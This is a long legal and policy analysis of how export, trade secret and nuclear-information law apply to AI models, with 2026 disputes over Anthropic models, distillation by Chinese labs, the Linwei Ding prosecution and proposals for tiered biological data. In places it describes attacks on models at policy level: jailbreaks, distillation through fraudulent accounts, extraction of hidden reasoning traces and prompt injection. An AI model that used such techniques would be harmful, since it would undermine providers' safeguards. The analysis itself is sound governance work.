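On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued the government in federal court in Washington. It had built its platform on Fable 5 and claimed a contractual right to use it, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). Legion argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and that Fable and its outputs were protected informational materials. It asked the judge to vacate the order and, The Next Web (2026) reported, signalled that it would seek an injunction.

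Commerce withdrew the order a week later, which left little for a court to vacate. American courts sometimes hear challenges to a policy that the government has dropped but could bring back, and Commerce had expressly kept that option. Even so, the case may never produce a ruling on whether access is an export.

Officials withdrew the order in two stages. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes the letter of 26 June, in which Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. He wrote that officials had evaluated the "diversion risks" and that suitable safeguards were in place. For several days, therefore, some users had access to the version with fewer safeguards while the more heavily protected one remained unavailable. That was reasonable if officials trusted those users, but it shows that their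 decision no longer depended on the model alone.

On 30 June Lutnick lifted the remaining controls. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for releasing models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) notes that this cooperation extends to future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane stresses that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing it and offered no hearing or appeal. Customers took no part in the negotiations, and some European lawmakers called the US government's power to shut off access a "kill switch".

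### How well a law on transfers controlled an ability

Anthropic ended access worldwide within an evening of the order because it controlled the servers running the models. No government could have done the same with weights that people had already downloaded. A drafter who wants to stop people using a dangerous hosted model should therefore regulate access, even though export law is better suited to regulating the file.

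Export law also distinguished between users by nationality, which had little to do with the hazard. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American criminal in Ohio could have kept using Fable, while a Canadian security researcher there would have needed a licence. Nationality matters if the worry is Chinese military intelligence, but much less if the worry is that a jailbreak lets anyone attack a hospital's computers.

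To resolve the dispute, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. The classifier applied to Americans and foreigners alike, and it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The weights stayed under Anthropic's control. In substance, Commerce had used a licence requirement for transfers to change what users could do with a service.

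A capability rule would have had to set in advance how much help with hacking was too much. Anthropic and several other companies have begun drafting a scale for rating jailbreaks, which might help define that limit. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon jailbreak would score low on the first measure. The companies being regulated shouldn't set the limit, but a regulator could use the same criteria to set one, and developers could then check their own models before launch. In June, other developers had no such standard. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary federal process for reviewing new models.

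The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not repeat Lutnick's theory when it wrote a general rule on remote access in November. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) deals with Chinese companies that rent computing power in other countries. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule controls the movement of chips, or a later change in their use, so BIS didn't have to say that renting a computer is an export. Wiley thinks the rule narrows the earlier position on remote access without overturning it.

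That approach works only if there is something to withhold. Morrison Foerster reports that data centres already serving such companies must get a licence within 90 days or "face future export restrictions", which matters only to data centres that will want more American chips. Chip controls also wouldn't have helped in June, when the concern was foreigners using an American model on servers that already had their chips.

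Mayer Brown suggests BIS could instead list dangerous models in 0Y521, a holding category for items that don't yet have a permanent entry, once it identifies the technical features that concern it. Other developers would then at least know whether their models were covered. But a listing only controls exports of the listed item, so without a new statute BIS would still have to explain how a model that never leaves its server has been exported.

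## Protecting weights as trade secrets

In June 2026 nobody had stolen the weights of Fable or Mythos. If someone had, Anthropic could have used trade secret law, which gives the owner of valuable confidential information a claim against people who wrongfully acquire, use or disclose it. That law suits the theft of a weights file well, but it is much harder to apply to distillation, in which a rival copies some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights.

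### What an owner must prove

Most US states have adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, whose definition of a trade secret appears in *A Legal Risk Taxonomy for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The information must have economic value because others don't generally know it and can't readily discover it by proper means, and its owner must make reasonable efforts to keep it secret. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 uses much the same definition and lets owners sue in federal court.

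The owner then has to show misappropriation. A person misappropriates a secret by acquiring it through improper means, or by using or disclosing it when they know, or should know, that it was obtained wrongfully or in confidence. Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation and breach of a duty of secrecy. Independent discovery is lawful, and National Law Review stresses that reverse engineering a publicly available product is lawful too.

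The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 adds two crimes. For theft of trade secrets, prosecutors must prove that the thief intended the secret to economically benefit someone other than its owner, and intended or knew that the theft would harm the owner. For economic espionage, they must prove that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body acting for one. Both crimes cover unauthorised copying, even if the thief never used the secret.

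The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 sets the same three conditions: secrecy, commercial value that comes from secrecy, and reasonable protective steps. It forbids unauthorised copying but lets people study and test a product they have lawfully obtained, unless a contract or other valid duty restricts them. It also covers goods that benefit significantly from a stolen secret. That might include a product built on stolen weights, if a court treats software as goods.

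### Applying the elements to weights

If the owner of the 70-billion-parameter model has never published it, its weights are secret even if millions of people use the hosted version. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) mentions researchers who rebuilt a hosted model by querying it, but the models targeted in such early work were far simpler than a language model. Nobody has a practical way to recover 70 billion exact values from a chatbot's answers.

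To qualify as a trade secret, weights must be valuable because they are secret. The weights of a leading model are valuable, since a thief saves the cost of training. But if another company publishes an equally good model for free, the owner may have trouble showing that its own weights are still worth much to a competitor. The danger a model poses doesn't affect whether it meets this requirement.

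Reasonable protection depends on the circumstances. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends encrypting weights when they move between systems, granting access only when someone needs it, blocking copies to personal storage and changing the encryption keys when a model goes from training into service. An owner probably needn't take all these steps to have a trade secret, and a successful theft doesn't prove that the owner's precautions were inadequate. But the trade secret claim would be weak if every contractor could copy the 140 GB file from a shared drive.

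An employee who secretly takes the weights file home has probably misappropriated it, even if they never use or share it. Criminal liability is less certain, because the employee may not have intended anyone to benefit. Someone who fine-tunes or quantises the stolen weights changes the numbers but is still using the secret. A competitor that trains an equally capable model from scratch has done nothing wrong, because the owner has a right in this set of numbers but not in what they enable a computer to do.

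Trade secret law is formally a rule about information, but with weights it works more like a rule about artifacts. Unlike a recipe, which a thief can use after reading it, stolen weights are usable only by someone who has the file, so a court that gets every copy back has largely undone the theft.

### Why copyright is an uncertain alternative

Unlike trade secrecy, copyright survives publication, which would be a large advantage for developers, but it is doubtful that copyright protects weights at all. American law requires a human author, and *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* contrasts weights with handwritten code for this reason.

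A developer could answer that a photographer doesn't place each dot in a picture either. People shape the weights by choosing the training data, the architecture and the goal of training. The comparison is imperfect because a photographer has a fair idea of how the picture will look, while a developer can't foresee any of the weights. Training also sets the weights purely to improve performance, and copyright protects expression, not methods or functions.

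The uncertainty over copyright matters most for open-weight models. If a developer has copyright in the weights, it can enforce its licence against anyone who copies them. Without copyright, the licence is only a contract, and someone who gets the file from a friend may never have agreed to it. Even a valid copyright wouldn't stop distillation, since the student model has different weights and usually different code.

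### The Linwei Ding case

The best-known American prosecution over AI trade secrets didn't concern weights. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. During that time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and was founding another. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the documents to his own computer.

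They described the equipment that trains and runs Google's models, including its custom chips, network cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. Ding had told potential investors that he could build such a machine by copying and modifying Google's technology.

Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that Ding's lawyer told the jury his client had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents. The jury still convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

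On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts, which made up half of that verdict, because prosecutors hadn't proved that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Prosecutors had evidence that Ding applied to a state-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai and wrote that he would help China reach the international level in computing power. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* explains that the case fell short because a commercial recipient in China is not the Chinese government.

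The theft counts each carried up to ten years in prison. Ding's lawyers asked for three months of home confinement, arguing that Google had suffered no actual loss (MLex, *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case*, 2026). On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced him to a year minus a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, and Ding is appealing his conviction.

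No comparable prosecution over stolen weights seems to have reached a verdict. Prosecutors could expect the same difficulty in proving that a foreign government was meant to benefit. They could also expect the defense to dispute the owner's loss, because the owner still has the weights after someone copies them. A judge might answer that the thief got something very expensive to make. Neither argument has much to do with the harm the stolen model could do to the public.

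Besides going to court, the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities on 19 October under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a 2022 law on foreign theft of trade secrets, as OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026) records. They were Ding's company Shanghai Zhisuan, the start-up programme MiraclePlus, which had given it seed money, and three entities linked to MiraclePlus. China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and said the country's AI progress had nothing to do with stolen secrets, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

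### Is distillation misappropriation?

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of harvesting Claude's answers to train their own models. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, repeats Anthropic's figures of more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The average is under 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach, so the unusual feature was the network of false accounts.

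Distillation is common. Sokhansanj cites Elon Musk, who admitted while testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and said that AI companies generally do this to one another.

Distillation is arguably lawful because the distiller receives only ordinary replies, which aren't secret since providers send them to anyone with an account. The weights are secret, but they stay on the server. *You wouldn’t steal a car or clone Claude* reaches a similar conclusion under the EU directive and sees no obvious reason to treat questioning a public AI service differently from testing a product one has bought. Automating the work doesn't change this, because trade secret law has never required reverse engineering to be difficult or expensive, and restricts it only when the work involves some other violation of the law, as *Cheap Reverse Engineering and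 What It Will Do* (2026) notes.

Distillers often breach the provider's terms of service, which commonly forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs. *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?* argues that a knowing breach of such a term removes the protection for reverse engineering. On this view, a customer of a hosted model has only a conditional licence, unlike someone who buys a boxed product, and getting round access controls would be improper means. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* treats it as an open question whether breaching the terms has this effect. A Rutgers commentary asks whether judges will compare clever prompting to taking apart a purchased product or to flying over an unfinished factory to see inside. An American court held such a flight improper in 1970, even though anyone may use the sky.

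The false accounts strengthen the second argument, since the statute lists misrepresentation as an improper means. But improper means only matter if the person obtained a secret, and someone who joins a public library under a false name doesn't obtain one by reading the books.

The closest precedent that favours the providers is *Compulife v. Newman*, a 2020 appeal about life insurance quotes. The defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million quotes from a public website in four days. Each quote was public, but the court held that taking so many could still misappropriate the database they came from. Providers could argue that millions of model answers likewise add up to something secret. But the bot copied part of an existing database, while a distiller who collects millions of Claude's answers gets no part of Claude's weights, and many of those answers didn't exist until the distiller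 asked for them.

Providers have a stronger case if a distiller gets something they try to hide, such as a model's full private reasoning before it answers. In July Sokhansanj saw no evidence that this was happening. According to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, by October Anthropic was alleging that distillers were using large numbers of requests to extract reasoning traces, and it restricted customers' ability to alter a conversation's history. If Anthropic can prove the allegation, its case will look much more like a trade secret claim, because it can point to specific information that it kept from ordinary users and that a distiller took by a trick.

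No American court has settled the point. A lawsuit by OpenEvidence, a medical AI company, might have helped clarify it. The suit concerned prompt injection, the use of crafted inputs to make a model disregard its instructions. Steptoe's *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models* reports that the company dropped its trade secret and copyright claims after the defendant challenged them, while its contract claims survived a motion to dismiss.

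Contract is therefore the more obvious route, but it binds only those who accepted the terms. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* warns that if the distiller publishes the student model, the provider may have no claim against anyone who downloads it. It is also hard in practice to sue a company in Beijing for breach of terms that someone accepted under a false name.

Sokhansanj thinks the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, is more promising than trade secret law. Since the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren*, breaking a website's terms generally doesn't violate the Act, but returning under a false identity after the provider has closed an account might. The Act seems to fit the accusations against the Chinese laboratories better than trade secret law does, because the claim would be about how they got access, and no one would have to decide who owns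 a model's answers.

### The accusation against Moonshot and what followed

On 22 July the White House's technology director, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of building an internal platform for large-scale, covert distillation of American models. The company had just launched Kimi K3, which some independent rankings placed among the world's three best models. Chow (2026) reports in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios named Claude Fable 5 as the target. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and the Entity List were "on the table". Companies need a licence to send US-controlled items to foreign organisations on that list.

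China rejected the accusation and said its AI industry had progressed independently, according to *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (The News International, 2026). Researchers outside the Chinese government were also sceptical, and those interviewed for *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) pointed to a lack of evidence. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, who doubted that distillation could explain K3's performance. Ball works for OpenAI, so he had little reason to defend a Chinese rival.

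The dates also make it unlikely that Fable 5 accounts for most of what K3 can do. Because of the June shutdown, the public had been able to use Fable 5 for less than three weeks in total when K3 appeared in mid-July. That is enough time to collect answers and fine-tune a model on them, but Moonshot could have learned more from earlier Claude models.

The number of exchanges doesn't show how much distillation helps. Sokhansanj notes that DeepSeek had the fewest exchanges of the three accused laboratories, 150,000, but makes some of China's most powerful models, which suggests that distillation isn't the main reason for its success. Yet distillation can work with far fewer examples, so those exchanges could matter a good deal. A safety rule should depend on whether distillation transfers dangerous abilities and whether the student model keeps the teacher's safeguards, and Sokhansanj wants CAISI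 to test both.

Congress had started work before the accusation. The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, a House bill introduced in April, targets foreign adversaries who extract "key technical features" from closed, American-owned models. The bill would create a public list of attackers and make them eligible for the Entity List and for asset-freezing sanctions, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43 to 0 (The Lobby, 2026). The Congressional Budget Office (2026) estimates that it would cost about $35 million to carry out through 2031. Under the bill, officials could act against a distiller without first persuading a judge that a chatbot's answers are trade secrets.

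The bill does not appear to have become law. In mid-November, Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. A second, bipartisan bill from October would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write guidance on defending against distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). Zhou found that by mid-October the government had put no Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation, despite Bessent's warning.

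In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China concluded in a joint report that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models, and recommended penalizing illicit extraction. The doubts raised by Ball and others support a weaker claim about the cause of that progress, although the committees also had classified briefings.

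### What the law leaves to the owner

Trade secret law protects the owner's commercial advantage, so the weights of a model that generates landscapes may qualify while those of a more dangerous model don't. Lukosiute's altered version of Evo 2, for example, may have gained too little commercial value from secrecy to qualify. The criminal provision on theft has a similar gap. Someone who steals weights to attack a hospital's computers may not intend any economic benefit, so prosecutors would probably rely on other laws.

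The owner also has no duty under trade secret law to keep a dangerous model secret. If the company with the hacking model publishes it, nobody can use trade secret law to object, and the company's trade secret rights in the weights end at once. If a thief publishes the file, the secret is usually lost as well. The company can still sue the thief, but it is unlikely to recover the copies, and people who downloaded them innocently may not be liable.

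Secrecy can get in the way of safety. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls trade secret law a poor way to protect the public interest, partly because companies can claim secrecy for information that wouldn't qualify, and outsiders can't check the claim without seeing the information. A rule that gives safety testers access to weights should therefore bar developers from refusing on grounds of secrecy. It should also bind the testers to confidentiality, so that sharing the weights doesn't destroy the owner's trade secret rights.

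Trade secret law is still useful. It gives a company that wants to be able to sue a reason to encrypt its weights and limit access to them, which also keeps them from people who would misuse them. A court can order a thief to stop using the weights and return or delete every copy. In extraordinary cases a federal judge can have a drive seized before its holder knows about the lawsuit. Criminal penalties may deter employees who have careers to lose, although a sentence of less than a year is modest compared with what a rival might pay for a leading model. Unlike export controls, these remedies also apply when one American company steals from another.

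However, trade secret law requires only the security that is reasonable for protecting a business secret. If a model could help novices break into hospitals, a legislature would have to impose a separate duty to protect its weights and base the required level of security on the harm a theft could cause.

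## Restricting dangerous knowledge in and from models

Trade secret law does not stop the owner of a dangerous model from publishing it. US nuclear law does restrict the publication of information about atomic weapons. Since 1946, it has treated this information as secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. This is the strongest form of the information framing in US law, so it is a good test of how well that framing suits models.

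In 2011 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that could cause harm or help someone cause it. The information can be a detailed blueprint, a general idea without any details, or a reminder that some public fact matters, which saves an attacker from searching through thousands of facts that don't. Bostrom's list of hazards includes spoilers for stories, so calling something an information hazard doesn't show that the law should restrict it.

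### Restricted Data

Under the Atomic Energy Act, Restricted Data is all data on designing, making or using atomic weapons, on producing nuclear material such as enriched uranium, and on using that material to generate energy, except what the government has declassified. Quist explains in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* that it differs from other classified information in two ways. Other government information becomes classified only when an official decides it should be, while Restricted Data needs no such decision, which is why people call it "born secret". It also doesn't have to come from the government. A physicist who works out a weapon design alone at home has done nothing illegal, but may not show it to anyone without clearance and might not be allowed to keep it.

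An early draft of the 1946 law would have restricted technical information and left basic science free. Congress found it too hard to draw a line between the two and controlled both.

The law is narrower in practice than its definition of Restricted Data. To convict someone of communicating such data, prosecutors must show that the person intended to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or had reason to believe the data would be used that way. Under a 1998 regulation, only the Secretary of Energy or the deputy can designate privately produced information as Restricted Data, and they must do so personally and in writing. The Secretary first did so in June 2001, for information about using lasers to separate isotopes.

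### The *Progressive* case

The U.S. government has only once gone to court to stop a private publisher from releasing Restricted Data. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (W.D. Wis. 1979), it sued a political magazine over an article about how hydrogen bombs work. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had based the article on interviews and public sources. The magazine sent it to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. Officials replied that parts of it were Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite them, but the magazine decided to publish the article unchanged.

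The government admitted that some of the information was already public, but argued that the danger lay in presenting certain concepts together for the first time. Judge Warren agreed that the article contained vital concepts he couldn't find in public sources. He doubted that it was a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many scientists, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country build one sooner. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe press freedom, while wrongly allowing it could contribute to nuclear war. After suggesting mediation, he issued an injunction that was, as far as he knew, the first of its kind in American history.

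Warren's comparison of mistakes should be applied with care, because a large enough catastrophe could justify suppressing almost any information, however little it contributed to the danger. Warren did at least find that publication could materially shorten the time some countries needed. A rule on AI answers should require a similar finding about what the answers would contribute.

The defence had evidence that the secret was easy to work out. In affidavits in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, scientists said the basic concept took up eleven lines of the manuscript and suggested that many competent scientists could work it out from public documents. In a recording from MPR (1979), a public radio network, the magazine's editor described a Milwaukee newspaper reporter who had spent a week in public libraries and then published an article on the same subject. The court order barred the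 editor from telling the public whether that article was accurate.

The injunction bound the magazine and its staff, but not other newspapers. After some of them printed the secret, the government gave up, and the magazine ran the article in November 1979, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. No appeal court ever ruled on the injunction, so it is a weak precedent. (Whether a court today would let the government stop the publication of weights is a separate constitutional question.)

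### Could weights be born secret?

In *AI "Born Secret"?*, Zhang and Henderson apply the Atomic Energy Act to models. They think a model that gives a user instructions for building a nuclear bomb may well be communicating Restricted Data, even if it assembled the answer from public sources. They treat the weights of open-weight and hosted models differently. If people can retrieve nuclear information from weights that anyone may download, the weights, or at least the part that holds the information, might be born secret. If a provider can stop a hosted model from revealing the information, perhaps only the outputs are secret.

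Like the European Data Protection Board's test for personal data, this makes the status of weights depend on who can access them. That is sensible in a rule about risk, but it fits the Atomic Energy Act badly, because a bomb design is Restricted Data even when it is locked in a safe. It would be more consistent to say that if weights contain the design, they contain it even on a private server, and that the developer communicates the design by publishing the weights.

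Weights most clearly contain secret information when the model can recite a secret document. The Munich court's reasoning about song lyrics would then apply, even if the text appears only after a prompt. If the model works out a weapon design itself, a better comparison is John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed an atomic bomb on paper in 1976 from public information. According to Zhang and Henderson, the government classified his work, but he could presumably have written the paper again. Weights that can derive a design resemble Phillips more than his paper, except that anyone who has the weights can copy them.

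Treating weights as Restricted Data would also make the whole file secret, along with everything harmless the model can do, and the developer's own staff would need clearances to work on it. In the *Progressive* case the government wanted to remove only certain passages, but nobody knows how to remove only the dangerous information from a model with 70 billion weights.

The Act's requirement of intent or "reason to believe" might protect developers less than they hope. Zhang and Henderson point out that Warren inferred the magazine's reason to believe largely from the danger of the information, and that AI companies have publicly warned that their models may help people build weapons. But officials had told the magazine in advance that its article contained Restricted Data. A company that issues a general warning about future models knows much less about any particular answer than the magazine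 knew about its article. If courts treated such warnings as proof of knowledge, companies would have a reason to stop issuing them.

Developers also can't easily tell whether a model's bomb design is correct, because checking it requires secret knowledge that few people outside government have. Zhang and Henderson therefore want a clear process for government testing that smaller developers can use too. They also warn state legislators that the Act may override state rules on nuclear information, including parts of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on AI safety that the governor vetoed.

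### Answers as controlled technical data

Export law restricts technical information on many subjects besides nuclear weapons. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover technical data on military items, and the Commerce Department's regulations cover dual-use technology. In Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, Khawam argues that both sets of regulations already apply to what models write, because they define controlled information by what it is for, regardless of who or what produced it.

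The Law Reform Institute worked with an expert who used to classify military items for the State Department to test models from four leading American developers, using plain questions and no jailbreaks. Every model gave information that would probably count as ITAR-controlled in at least one category of military equipment. Nobody built anything to check the answers, so the test doesn't show whether they were correct or how much they would help a foreign army.

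If a user in China gets a radar schematic from an American chatbot, Khawam concludes that the exporter must be the company that developed and deployed the model, since the user is the recipient and the company decides who has access and what safeguards to use. The company can face civil penalties even if it didn't know about the export, and a user's jailbreak wouldn't automatically relieve it of liability. The Atomic Energy Act, by contrast, requires at least a reason to believe that the data will be misused. British export law falls between the two. Azman's *Owning the Code, Losing Control* explains that an exporter there may need a licence if it knows or suspects that a system's outputs could support a weapons programme. Strict liability seems harsh when nobody at the company has seen the answer, but it prevents a company from avoiding liability by choosing not to test its model.

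The exclusions for public information would cover many answers but not all. A model may combine scattered facts into something nobody has published, as Morland was accused of doing, and its reply to one user isn't itself a publication. The two sets of rules also define public information differently. Commerce accepts an unrestricted public website, while ITAR lists particular channels, such as bookshops, libraries and some university research, so the same web page might be exempt under one and not the other.

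These rules work reasonably well for an engineer who wants to email a drawing abroad. The drawing already exists, the engineer knows who will receive it, and the company can have an expert classify it before it leaves. Khawam says this classification often takes hours. If a chatbot service gave a billion answers a day and its filters picked out one in a million, experts would have 1,000 answers a day to review. At three hours each, that would take 375 experts working eight-hour days, and every user would expect a reply within seconds. The experts would also need to know each user's nationality and location, which users can lie about. The same answer might need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, count as a deemed export for a South African in the United States, and be forbidden for a Russian in Russia.

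A company could instead block every topic on the control lists, but the lists cover so much of aerospace, computing and manufacturing that the model would lose much of its value to engineers and students. Khawam recommends strict expectations for the most sensitive technologies, looser ones for the rest, and some allowance for what foreign models can already do. This approach seems right, though it gives up much of the precision that makes a control list useful.

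The theory also depends on there being a provider. Khawam leaves open-weight models aside, but they would expose a serious gap in the theory. If someone in Moscow runs a downloaded model on their own computer, the model generates the radar schematic there, without it crossing a border or passing through any company's filter.

### Restricting biological data before training

A government can also act before training, by restricting the data a model would learn from. The idea has attracted most interest in biology, partly because genome and protein models, as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes, can't recognize a user's intent or refuse a request, so any safeguard has to work some other way.

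*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels by how much it would probably help a model acquire dangerous abilities. Nearly all biological data would fall in the lowest level, which has no restrictions.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below | Open |
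| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| 2 | Traits of viruses that could cause animal pandemics, such as which species they infect | Users with verified identities |
| 3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect people, such as how easily they spread | Approved uses, in a secure computing environment |
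| 4 | What makes potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than known natural strains | Screening in advance, with the tightest monitoring |

In the secure environments, researchers would bring their code to the data, and only checked results could leave. The raw weights of a model trained there on highly hazardous data would have to stay inside. This rule regulates the weights as an artifact, but unusually, it is triggered by the data used to train them, which the operator has on record, so nobody has to decide whether the weights contain anything dangerous.

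Tiered access has a precedent in nuclear law. Under eCFR's *Permits for Access to Restricted Data* (1976), an American company can apply for nuclear information with civil uses. It must show a potential use in its business for most data at the lower "Confidential" level, and a need for "Secret" data. These permits do not give access to weapons information.

Bloomfield and colleagues want an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the biological rules and apply them to private laboratories as well as publicly funded ones. They also want deadlines and a right of appeal, because committees at the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, can take months to decide on requests for genetic data.

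The levels would apply only to newly created data, so they wouldn't have stopped Black and colleagues, who fine-tuned Evo 2 on existing virus sequences. They could still matter for future models. The UK's AI Security Institute found in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) that filtering the training data of protein models worked but might not survive fine-tuning. An attacker would need suitable data to undo a filter by fine-tuning, and the levels might put the best data out of reach.

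The proposal also assumes that a model can acquire a dangerous ability only from data closely related to it. Bloomfield and colleagues expect laboratory measurements of what a virus does to matter more than its genetic sequence alone. They acknowledge that several models already predict how well viruses thrive from sequences alone, and that the levels would need revision if this worked generally. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports another result that casts doubt on the assumption. Testers got the protein model ESM3 to reconstruct known hazardous proteins, although its developers had removed sequences of concern from the training data.

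In February 2026 some of the same researchers made their case for data controls in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published in *Science*. More than 100 researchers had already endorsed the general idea after a conference on biotechnology. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) contrasted their position with the White House's Genesis Mission, which aims to train AI on huge scientific datasets to speed up research.

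The University of Virginia blog post *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raised a more specific objection. Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January 2020, and vaccine makers were using such data before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Studies of how the virus entered cells and evaded antibodies might have fallen into level 3 or 4. The proposal includes an exception for outbreaks, but a panel would have had to invoke it before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was. One remedy would be to keep data on any newly detected human virus open by default until the board decides otherwise, though this would leave some of the most hazardous data open for a while.

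Other proposals apply tiers to models and their answers. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a proposal from NTI, a security non-profit, to require stricter checks on users of riskier biological AI tools. *BioTIER* (2026) would keep a very small set of topics out of training data and refuse questions about them from general users. Vetted scientists could ask about a second set, and the rest of biology would stay open. These tiers suit hosted models best, because a provider can check who is asking.

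### Classifying AI research

Some people would restrict the knowledge of how to build powerful models. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines a scheme that would let an agency classify AI research, including private and academic work, much as the Atomic Energy Act does for nuclear research. It compares AI chips to fissile material and advances in algorithms to nuclear science. If a new training method would let many more people build dangerous models, keeping it secret might protect the public better than regulating those models one at a time.

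The best historical argument for this predates the Act. In 1940 physicists in the United States voluntarily withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. Quist recounts that German scientists measured the same property, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Secrecy worked there because it protected one specific result that a rival had missed. A training method that several well-funded laboratories are all looking for would probably stay secret for less time.

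Mark and Scher themselves raise serious difficulties. Someone who learns how a nuclear weapon works still needs materials that are very hard to get, whereas someone who learns a better training method may need only computers that are on sale. They think monitoring compliance would be extremely difficult, and cite the US airman who posted top-secret documents in online chat rooms to show how easily secrets now leak. Prosecutors sometimes avoid such cases because a trial could reveal more secrets. No US agency has the power to classify AI research in this way, so Congress would have to create it, and courts would be suspicious of any order that stopped researchers from publishing.

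Secrecy can also make work less safe. The wartime bomb project told people only what they needed for their own jobs, and according to Quist this allegedly almost led to an accidental nuclear chain reaction at a plant in Oak Ridge. If AI methods were secret, fewer outsiders could find their faults.

A law that classified a training method would also have to specify whether weights produced with it are classified. Someone who obtained the weights probably couldn't work out the method from them, but could use all the capabilities it had given the model.

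### A manual, an assembled answer and a skill

Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model can recite a classified weapons manual, assemble a weapon design from published papers and find flaws in hospital software.

The information framing suits the manual because the manual is already a secret document. The law can also act against whoever put it in the training data. Lexpert's *Export controls in the age of AI and LLMs* warns that under Canadian rules a developer who trains a model on controlled plans or specifications already risks a violation, because users might extract the information. The extraction test would have to be secret too, since the prompt would quote the manual. If the test extracted the manual's contents, the government could forbid the release of the weights and the developer could train a new model without the manual. If the test didn't extract them, the model might still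 contain them.

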